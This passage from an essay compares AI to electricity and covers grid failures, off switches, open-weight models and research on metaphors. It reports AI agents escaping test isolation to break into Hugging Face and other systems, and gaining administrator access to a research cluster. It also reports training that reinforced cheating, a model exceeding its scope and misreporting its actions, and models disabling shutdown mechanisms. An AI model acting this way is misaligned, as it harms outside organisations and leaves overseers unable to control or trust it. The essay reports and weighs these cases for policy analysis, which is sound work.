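Some electrical failures also hit everyone at once, and certifying appliances does not prevent them. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The official American and Canadian investigation traced it to northern Ohio, where an alarm system had stopped working shortly after two in the afternoon and the operators had not noticed. Between 3.05 and 3.41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Their current moved to other lines, and just before 4.06 a protective device disconnected another major line because it registered the overload as a short circuit. The failure then spread across the region in about seven minutes and shut down more than 500 generating units.

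Most of that equipment disconnected before it was damaged, as its designers intended. For example, a town might be supplied by three lines that can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each. If a second fails, the last would have to carry 180, so its breaker opens. The town loses power, but all three lines survive. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone, far more than the authorities had counted at the time.

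AI services could fail in the same way. If three suppliers each run at 80% of capacity and one goes down, its customers will turn to the other two, which would then have to run at 120%. Queuing requests would keep them from collapsing, but a hospital or an emergency dispatcher may not be able to wait. Software can also fail in many places at once without an overload. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A bad update to a widely used model might be harder to spot because the model would keep answering.

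The grid and AI are also starting to depend on each other. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia made about 1,500 megawatts of data centres switch to backup supplies almost simultaneously. This protected the data centres but suddenly left the grid with too much power, and operators had to lower the voltage. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that Altman met power-company executives in Colorado Springs in September 2026 and discussed using OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, to defend the grid. OpenAI's own agents had carried out a large cyberattack that July. AI may well find weaknesses in the grid that human staff would miss, but a power company that relies on it for defence needs to be able to restart after a blackout without help from a distant data centre that may also have lost power.

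Grid operators have to plan so that losing any one line or power station doesn't bring down the rest. Reliability rules in the United States were voluntary before Congress passed a law in 2005 to make them binding. Since January 2025 the European Union has applied a similar idea to banks, which must have plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A hospital that depends on AI could prepare in a similar way by arranging a second supplier, keeping an open-weight model on its own machines, or making sure enough of its staff can still do the work themselves.

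## Agency, direction and the power to switch AI off

A second supplier helps a hospital when its AI stops working, but it doesn't help people stop an AI system that they no longer want running. Thinking of AI as a utility suggests that they could cut the power. In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, President Barack Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it out of the wall if an AI was about to get out of hand. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought people would still feel greatly humbled.

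The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A utility delivers an inert input, which does nothing until somebody uses it.
2. The customer alone decides what the input does.
3. The supplier can cut off the supply at any time.
4. Control of the technology therefore depends on who holds the switch.

All three premises are nearly true of electricity, but all are weaker for AI. Current can do harm that nobody intended, as when it killed John Feeks in New York, but it has no aims, and an engineer who knows the circuit can calculate where it will flow.

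### Whether AI is an inert input

Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, accepted Ng's comparison because AI, like electricity, can raise productivity in many industries. But they thought AI differed from most earlier technologies in ways that made it harder to govern. They wrote that intelligence "takes action", partly independently and in ways that are hard to predict in detail. This is part of AI's appeal, since it lets people solve problems they otherwise couldn't and pay less attention to easy ones. It also means a system may do something dangerous for reasons nobody foresaw.

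They did not see AI as a new life form "meeting its own spontaneously-generated goals". They used the word "agent" for anything that creates change, even a chemical catalyst, so electric current would be an agent too. But they called an agent more intelligent if it could achieve more goals in more varied surroundings. Electric current has no goals, and it heats a wire regardless of what anyone wants.

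Some AI fits the idea of an inert input. A trained model in storage is a file of numbers, and a model that only answers questions leaves the reader to decide what to do next. But an AI agent chooses the steps and carries them out. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its data-storage bill. The agent could compress old files, move them to a cheaper service or delete the backups. Any of these would lower the bill, and the company might not learn which one the agent chose until it needed a backup. Electricity can power a machine that deletes files, but somebody has to build the machine and direct it to those files.

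In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could find security flaws, with weaker safeguards than its products have. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, whose agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. They got around both restrictions and shared what they found. METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

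The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer but continued because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring made no such check, and the intrusion did not improve their results. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution.

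This case partly supports the view that AI is a tool. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's early statement that the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. But according to OpenAI's fuller account in August, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information for the group, and they did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. Even on the most innocent reading, people set the goal and the agents chose to pursue it by breaking into another company. A buyer of electricity has no reason to worry about unauthorised methods, because electricity doesn't choose methods.

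More cases came to light over the next two months. An experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that agents found digital keys to data at the US Department of Education but collected only public information. The evaluation company Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

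These cases are hard to turn into a rate. A hundred organisations could be a lot or very few, depending on how many tasks the agents carried out in the same months. The July tests also ran with reduced safeguards. The cases are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and affect outsiders, but an ordinary customer can't use them to estimate how often that will happen.

OpenAI found a similar tendency in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October but shelved in late September. In tests, Rai writes, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. The model had also become less inclined to give up when a task was difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI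 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

The trade-off is awkward because persistence is much of what customers pay for. An agent saves little time if it stops to ask about every obstacle, but if it never asks, it will sometimes get around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose.

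### Who decides what a model does

OpenAI's customers do not supply all of a model's instructions, as they would if it were like electric current. Altman's wish that people "just use it for everything" suggests that they do, but OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, including when a customer asks for something else. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the document's "chain of command", in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers who build products on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within whatever the developers allow. A model is not supposed to act on its own view of what is good for the world. In an explanation of the document, OpenAI calls benefiting humanity the company's own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

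The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", though even that version had rules that no customer could change. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, faithfulness comes first and requires a model to understand what people intend and value instead of just following their words literally.

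*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the old and new versions of the spec and quotes some of the new examples. In one, a user asks for a chicken pad thai costing less than $20, and an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether it should add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant about it without asking. In another, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give its usual balanced account rather than one slanted to please a Democrat.

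Most customers would probably approve of both defaults, and they can ask for something different. But somebody at OpenAI chose those defaults, and many customers will never know there was a choice. Power companies set standards too: American homes get current at about 120 volts and 60 hertz, and manufacturers build appliances to match. That standard does not favour reading over cooking, or one political party over another. A model's rules on politics, privacy and risky requests can't be neutral in the same way, because any default will suit some customers better than others.

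The new Model Spec also requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag signs that their own behaviour or its supervision has gone wrong. A model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. Unless explicitly told otherwise, it must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test. These rules are relevant to the July incident in which agents in a test harmed a real company. But Mowshowitz regretted that OpenAI had moved its general principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

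These rules describe what OpenAI wants, and the company says its current models do not fully follow them. Training can also teach a model behavior that nobody specified. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model behind the July intrusion, it found that elaborate attempts to cheat had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had then reinforced them. Any customer of such a model would have been giving instructions to a system with tendencies the developer had not noticed.

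Customers still direct most of what happens in ordinary use, and a badly worded request can cause a lot of trouble on its own. But even a careful customer can't correct a tendency that came from training. The developer has to correct or at least disclose it, so AI developers, unlike power companies, have some responsibility for how customers' requests turn out.

### Stopping a model that its developer runs

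A developer is best able to cut off the supply of AI when its models run only on computers it controls. On 19 July OpenAI began stopping the tests that had led to the intrusion, and it later isolated the research model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Governments can also force a shutdown, as the United States did in June with two of Anthropic's models, and Representative Jayapal's bill would give the federal government a standing power to do so.

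OpenAI has also stopped much larger projects. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work. It paused again on 25 September, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Five days earlier, an agent that was supposed to be training offline had reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI had just disclosed the incidents involving government websites. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training.

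OpenAI thus twice halted some of its most valuable work, although fierce competition could have made stopping seem too expensive. But both pauses were voluntary, and the September one lasted about a week. The work that restarted on 1 October was training and internal use, so the episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI could withdraw a product that millions of people rely on. METR and Redwood Research had discovered new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls. OpenAI said that it had fixed them in the systems it was using, but the researchers had not yet confirmed every repair, according to 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей*. The restart therefore did not mean that outsiders had found the systems safe. OpenAI expects to need more pauses, Teknisk Ukeblad reports.

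Both pauses also came after the damage. A switch is useful only if the person holding it knows when to use it. OpenAI had the power to stop its agents all along, but in July it found out late that it needed to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the intrusion had begun more than two months earlier. One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the security staff repaired an outage that the agents had caused and happened to erase the messages, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand what the agents had been doing. Within days the agents were in contact again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)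 concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The response was much quicker in September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would have taken about 990 before staff stopped the run. A household fuse blows in a moment, and it needs no human judgement because it responds only to the current. No single measurement shows that an agent has exceeded its authority, so somebody has to work out what the agent was supposed to do, or build another AI system that can.

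The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about this delay in *Science* in 1960. He argued that if a machine acts so fast that people can't intervene before it has finished, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Governments may find it even harder than companies to know when to intervene. Brundage and Bryson recalled that when American drivers complained of Toyotas accelerating unexpectedly, the Department of Transportation needed NASA's help to examine the cars' control systems.

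A more unusual difficulty is that an AI system might interfere with the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out when a machine has a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose it wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. Call the value of its planned action *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows *U* and permits the action only when *U* is positive, the expected results are:

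acting at once = E[*U*]

switching off = 0

letting the person decide = E[max(*U*, 0)]

If the person always judges correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the alternatives. For example, if an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 6, because they block the action whenever it would be harmful. This advantage disappears if the machine is certain that the action is good. It also disappears if the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, because waiting is then worth only 2. With anyone less reliable, the machine would do better to ignore the switch.

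The model assumes a machine that cares about the person's interests and knows it might be mistaken about them. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee either. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave AI models simple problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it, and in one setting this happened in 97% of attempts. The most likely cause may be training that rewards finishing tasks, rather than anything like a wish to survive. The models could not have stopped the researchers from turning off the actual machines.

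A cloud provider's switches are mostly software, though. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An agent with that kind of access to the system that carries out stop commands could block them, and staff would have to disconnect the hardware. Keeping the controls on a system that the agents can't reach is therefore as important as having a switch.

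### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. The developer can remove it from its own website, but everyone who has a copy can still run it and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta sent removal requests to some sites, but copies kept circulating.

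Electricity has nothing quite like an open-weight model. A family can buy a generator and leave the grid, but it can't copy the generator for its neighbours at no cost, and it has to keep buying fuel. The closest thing to fuel for an open-weight model is computing power. The largest of these models need expensive chips, usually in a data centre, so a government could make one much less widely used by ordering cloud companies not to run it. The order wouldn't affect people with their own chips or companies in countries that ignored it, and smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop.

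Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to repair every copy. If OpenAI finds that a model it hosts has a dangerous tendency, it can replace the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the people most interested in the dangerous tendency will keep the old one.

OpenAI warned in its account of the July intrusion that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. Stopping one company's model may therefore only delay the spread of those abilities, as with the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra.

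Openness also protects people from whoever could switch a model off. A hospital keeps an open-weight model on its own machines so that no supplier or foreign government can turn it off. A rule that required every model to be stoppable from a central point would remove this protection, and the central point would attract attackers.

### When turning it off costs too much

Even when a switch works perfectly, using it can do too much harm. Power companies sometimes face this problem when they want to prevent fires. In October 2019 the Californian utility PG&E cut off about 738,000 customers because it feared that high winds would bring down its lines. One of its lines had started a fire that killed 85 people the year before. But the shutdown closed schools and businesses and endangered people who used medical equipment at home. The Stanford researcher Michael Wara estimated that it might have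 cost the state as much as $2.5 billion.

The same could happen with AI as people come to depend on it. Suppose a government learns that a widely used model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of damage if it runs for another day. If a day without the model would cost the country $20 million, the government should turn it off, because the expected damage is $100 million. A few years later, when banks and hospitals have built their work around the model, a day without it might cost $500 million. A government that compares the two costs would then leave the model running, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

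This example is simpler than any real decision, because nobody would know the probabilities so precisely and some damage can't be repaired with money. But companies already feel a mild form of the pressure, as OpenAI did when complaints led it to bring back GPT-4o within days. Relatively little depends on AI so far, so this is a good time to make stopping it less disruptive. Hospitals and banks can keep alternatives ready, and developers can build narrower controls that block one function or one group of agents while everything else keeps running, as separate circuit breakers do in a home.

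### AI as a tool that people can control

The best-known defence of the electrical comparison on control is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that institutions will shape AI as they shaped earlier technologies, and that AI is not a separate species that will determine its own future. A normal technology in this sense can still be important, as electricity was in transforming the economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, quotes them calling AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and saying that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

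Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that misreads instructions will usually fail where the harm is small. They add that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They accept that some models have behaved deceptively, but treat this as an engineering problem for developers to deal with before and after release. They also think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people can withhold it from a system however intelligent it is. They recommend familiar precautions such as monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs as the technology spreads.

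Their argument requires only that people can limit what an agent can reach and stop it when it goes wrong, not that AI be inert. A factory can safely use a powerful machine behind a guard in much the same way. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits their argument well. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release a more capable model, but kept it off the market after finding that it did not reliably stay within its authority. The company's response to the July intrusion also fits, because it mostly turned to ordinary engineering remedies, including stricter isolation and closer monitoring.

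In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that even very advanced AI might remain a set of tools. He thought people could get the benefits of general intelligence from many specialised services, without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term plans. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, deliver the result and stop. To develop a medicine, for instance, a company might use one service to search the research literature, another to propose molecules and a third to look for side effects, with people deciding what to do at each stage. Drexler thought such services could even automate AI research.

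His picture resembles a metered utility, where customers buy a fixed quantity of work for their own purposes. It also describes a lot of current AI, such as translation and email sorting. Its main weakness is commercial. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", that systems that can act and gather their own information will outperform those that only advise. If so, companies that want results will keep replacing bounded services with agents. Developers are selling more agents now, and many customers are glad to let the agents make the intermediate decisions.

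The July intrusion exposes a second weakness. OpenAI had given its agents something like Drexler's bounded tasks, and each was supposed to work on its own problem in isolation until the test ended. The system around the models imposed these boundaries, but the agents found ways to combine their work and computing power across separate tests and became far more capable as a group. Drexler's approach may still be the right one, but it depends on boundaries that agents can't get past.

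### Why critics reject the comparison

*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about how slowly AI will spread. Its main objection is that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not evidence of what kind of thing they are adopting. Electricity took decades to change factories, so it is a fair example of how long a general-purpose technology can take. But using it as an example of how controllable AI will be assumes that AI resembles electricity in that respect too, which is the point in dispute.

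The reply also disputes the idea that organisations will hold back access until a system has earned it. The US military already uses AI widely, and many people let AI answer their emails without reading what it writes. Competing developers have reason to tolerate models that make errors if that lets them move faster. OpenAI's pauses and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra count against the strongest version of this claim, although a company that pauses for a week or skips one release may still be moving faster than is safe.

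The events of July pose a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody had granted the agents access to Hugging Face, so a policy of granting access slowly would not have kept them out. The policy works only if a system cannot get past the barriers around it. It also relies on tests to show which systems should get more access, and newer models can often recognise a test.

The critic uses chess to question whether human supervision will last. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, which he said could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to the computer's speed and expect people to keep up in fields where nobody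 can do much better than skilled humans already do. The critic's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

A person can supervise a system that is better at the job than they are, just as a passenger who can't drive can tell a taxi driver to stop. But a supervisor who can no longer tell good steps from bad ones will approve nearly everything. This is more likely to happen when an agent works for hours on a specialised problem than when it books a restaurant table.

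The critic's argument is weaker when it relies on some of the imagined disasters, such as an AI that enslaves humanity to solve a mathematical problem. These stories don't explain how an AI would gain that much power while people tried to prevent it. The warning about biological weapons is more practical, because a person could do enormous harm with an AI that did exactly as it was told. The off switch would be little help, since the supplier might see only ordinary questions about biology.

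Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, rejected the idea that AI is a tool. In his October 2025 essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", he wrote that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and don't fully understand the result. He recalled an experiment at OpenAI about a decade ago, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game for points. Even while its boat was on fire, the program kept circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race, because that scored more points. In August 2026, OpenAI used the same game to explain the July intrusion, as an early example of a system that earns its reward in a way nobody intended.

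David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that would suit it. Clark does have a commercial interest, as do the executives who call AI a utility. His account of the boat is accurate, but the word "creature" invites unsupported inferences of its own. It conveys how hard AI is to predict, but probably makes it sound harder to stop than it is. Animals have evolved needs, and nobody can copy an animal, pause it or restore it to last week's condition, whereas developers can do all of these things with a model they host.

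### What each side would count as evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already refuting both predictions. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and projected that they would draw level by mid-2027. By those figures, the prediction had not yet failed. On persuasion, the reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, won most of the debates in which one side was more persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a person loses nothing by changing their opinion in a debate.

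Even if AI passed both tests, it might still be controllable. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, and nobody has trouble controlling them. The predictions test how powerful AI could become, but the argument about the switch also depends on how well people can contain AI.

The two camps are closer on that question than their slogans suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in *Asterisk* with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI escaping human control within a few years. They agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what its developers intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years. Much of their disagreement is about how soon such a system is likely to arrive.

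Incidents in ordinary use would be better evidence about control than debates or forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if agents become more capable while serious breaches of authority become rarer, with only better isolation and monitoring. Their critics will have the better case if breaches continue despite those measures, or if agents outside the laboratory interfere with attempts to stop them. An absence of reported incidents would be weaker evidence, because in July the developer took weeks to recognise the problem.

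The comparison would require developers to publish how many tasks their agents carry out, how many times the agents exceed their authority, and how long staff take to notice and stop them. Electric utilities already report how often their customers lose power and for how long. For AI agents, the public has only isolated figures, such as those from September, when OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to raise an alert and its staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

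## Whether the choice of comparison changes decisions

Jack Clark calls AI a creature, while Narayanan and Kapoor call it a tool. Presumably they expect readers to act on these words. Whether readers do is separate from whether either word is accurate. People can make a bad decision because an accurate comparison made them forget something important, and a misleading comparison does little harm if everyone ignores it.

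"Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds" (1983), by Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner, reports an early experiment on this question that was about electricity itself. Students answered questions about simple circuits. Some pictured electric current as water in pipes, and others pictured it as a crowd moving through passages. Those who pictured water tended to do better on questions about combining batteries, and those who pictured a crowd tended to do better on questions about resistors connected side by side. Adding a second resistor this way increases the total current, just as a second gate lets a crowd out faster, but someone who thinks of a resistor as an obstacle might expect the current to fall.

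Circuit problems have correct answers, so it is easy to see when a comparison has misled someone. Experiments on policy can show whether a comparison changes people's answers but not whether it improves them, because most policy questions have no correct answer.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They first asked 28 people what a city should do about a real virus or a real wild beast. People wanted to find the source of the virus and stop its spread, and they wanted to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it.

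A group of 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half of the reports described crime as a beast preying on the city and half as a virus infecting it, but all gave the same statistics. Students who read about a beast were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus put more emphasis on reducing poverty and improving education.

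In a second experiment, 347 people online read that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city, and the two versions differed by only that word. In the "beast" group, 71% of people wanted enforcement, compared with 54% in the "virus" group. The metaphor changed the answers of about one in six people, though most people in both groups wanted enforcement. When asked what had influenced them most, participants generally pointed to the crime statistics.

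The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. It affected which aspect of the problem people chose to investigate when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what comes after it. If that is right, the electricity comparison should have the most influence at the start of a speech, which is where Karpathy put it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that metaphors also affected people who chose from a list of policies instead of suggesting their own.

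Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that none of these experiments had a neutral version. They added one that said "Crime is a problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked about people's preferences before and after reading. They also suspected that other figurative phrases in the report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", might be contributing to the effect, so they wrote a version without them. One experiment was in Dutch and used the real city of Almere. None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. People became keener on enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they saw.

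Steen and colleagues calculated that their first three experiments each had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that they needed at least 967 people to detect a small effect reliably, recruited enough for the fourth experiment, and still found no effect.

A year later, the original researchers reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted but the metaphors still had an influence. They said that such studies need carefully controlled materials and up-to-date information on what people already think. The results also depend on how answers are scored. The 2013 study counted neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach as enforcement, though outreach could just as well count as social reform. The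 effect may be real, but politicians could not rely on it because it depends on such details.

Research on other topics also suggests that the average effect is small. In a 2002 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and a change in attitude. That correlation accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes.

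These averages may understate the influence of a comparison that a speaker develops at length. Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis allowed for this in their 2019 meta-analysis of political metaphors, which separated changes to individual words from changes to the concept behind a whole message. A speech that compares AI to electricity throughout is closer to the second. People in AI have also repeated the comparison for about a decade, whereas the online crime experiments took five or six minutes.

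### What Americans compare AI with

The largest study of the public's own metaphors for AI is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like". Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers combined the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), while 57 people (0.5%) described AI as a thief.

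Neither electricity nor a utility was among the 20. In the closest published answer, a respondent called AI "the new light bulb", after Edison's, and predicted that it would transform society. The researchers put it under "future shaper", which covered 5% of answers. The comparison therefore seems to be much more common among executives than among the people they address. This may be partly because the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, while most people who call AI the new electricity are talking about its effect on the economy.

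Cheng and colleagues then asked how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Frequency of AI use, age, gender, ethnicity and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding people's metaphors raised this to 15%. Software also scored how warm, competent and human-like people's answers made AI sound, and adding those scores raised the figure to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the same additions raised the figure from 10% to 18%. With everything else held equal, people who called AI a thief trusted it 0.6 points less on a five-point scale, while calling it a tool had almost no association with trust.

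None of this shows that a metaphor changes anyone's trust. An illustrator who has lost work to AI might call it a thief because she already distrusts it, and persuading her to call it electricity wouldn't restore that work. Many answers also included an opinion. Someone who writes that AI is like a wise old friend who gives helpful advice has already expressed trust in it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause and effect.

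They also describe the sample as nationally representative, which is hard to accept. About two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among American adults, and their average age was under 38. The study is better evidence of the range of metaphors people use than of how common each one is.

Researchers have to assign people a comparison to find out whether it changes their attitudes. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues did this in "Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration" (2020), where 260 people used what they thought was an AI travel assistant. Human operators secretly wrote the replies and didn't know which metaphor each user had seen. People rated the assistant higher when the metaphor suggested low competence, such as a toddler, than when it suggested high competence, such as a trained professional. In a separate test, however,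 people were more eager to try an assistant that sounded competent. An ambitious comparison may therefore attract customers and then disappoint them. Calling AI electricity could have the same effect, because people expect electricity to work every time.

That experiment was about a product, and a voter or minister judging AI policy has no such direct experience to correct a first impression. A good test for policy would randomly assign a few thousand people to read either a plain description of AI or one of several comparisons, including electricity, and then ask them all about the same proposals. Without the plain description, researchers could not tell which comparison had changed people's views.

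### How a comparison can reach the law

Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, describes five ways comparisons affect policy. A comparison can influence what engineers and investors choose to build, which academic fields study a technology, and which of its problems reach politicians. It can also affect which solutions officials consider and how legislators and judges fit the technology into existing law.

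Some of his examples are persuasive. When General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the idea of a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested in electric vehicles. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists have called the models collage tools that contain compressed copies of their work, while defenders have compared a model to an inspector who measures pictures without keeping them. A judge who accepts the collage comparison is more likely to find that the developer infringed copyright.

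Other examples are harder to interpret. For more than a decade, American officers called the internet "cyberspace" and described it as another domain of war, like land or sea. Maas credits the phrase with helping to create US Cyber Command. But foreign hackers were attacking military networks in those years, and the armed forces might well have set up a command whatever they called the internet.

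Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI and places "the new electricity" with fire and the internal combustion engine, under "generally enabling technology". He thinks these comparisons draw policymakers' attention to AI's use across many industries, the advantages of size, and inequality between workers and owners of capital. Autonomy and loss of control appear under other descriptions, such as "autonomous system". An official who thinks of AI only as electricity might therefore plan for unemployment but not for agents that exceed their instructions.

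*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the comparison has already influenced regulation in Europe. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk levels mainly by what people use them for. The paper attributes this to the idea that AI is enabling infrastructure, like electricity or steam power, whose danger depends on how it is used. It argues that regulators therefore pay too little attention to what a model can do before anyone deploys it.

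This is plausible, since the European Commission had compared AI with electricity in its 2018 strategy. But the EU had been regulating products according to their uses and risks for decades, so its officials could have reached the same design without the comparison. Even if the comparison did influence the first draft, lawmakers corrected it in the final law by adding duties for general-purpose models whatever their use. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

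### Is internet service like a telephone line?

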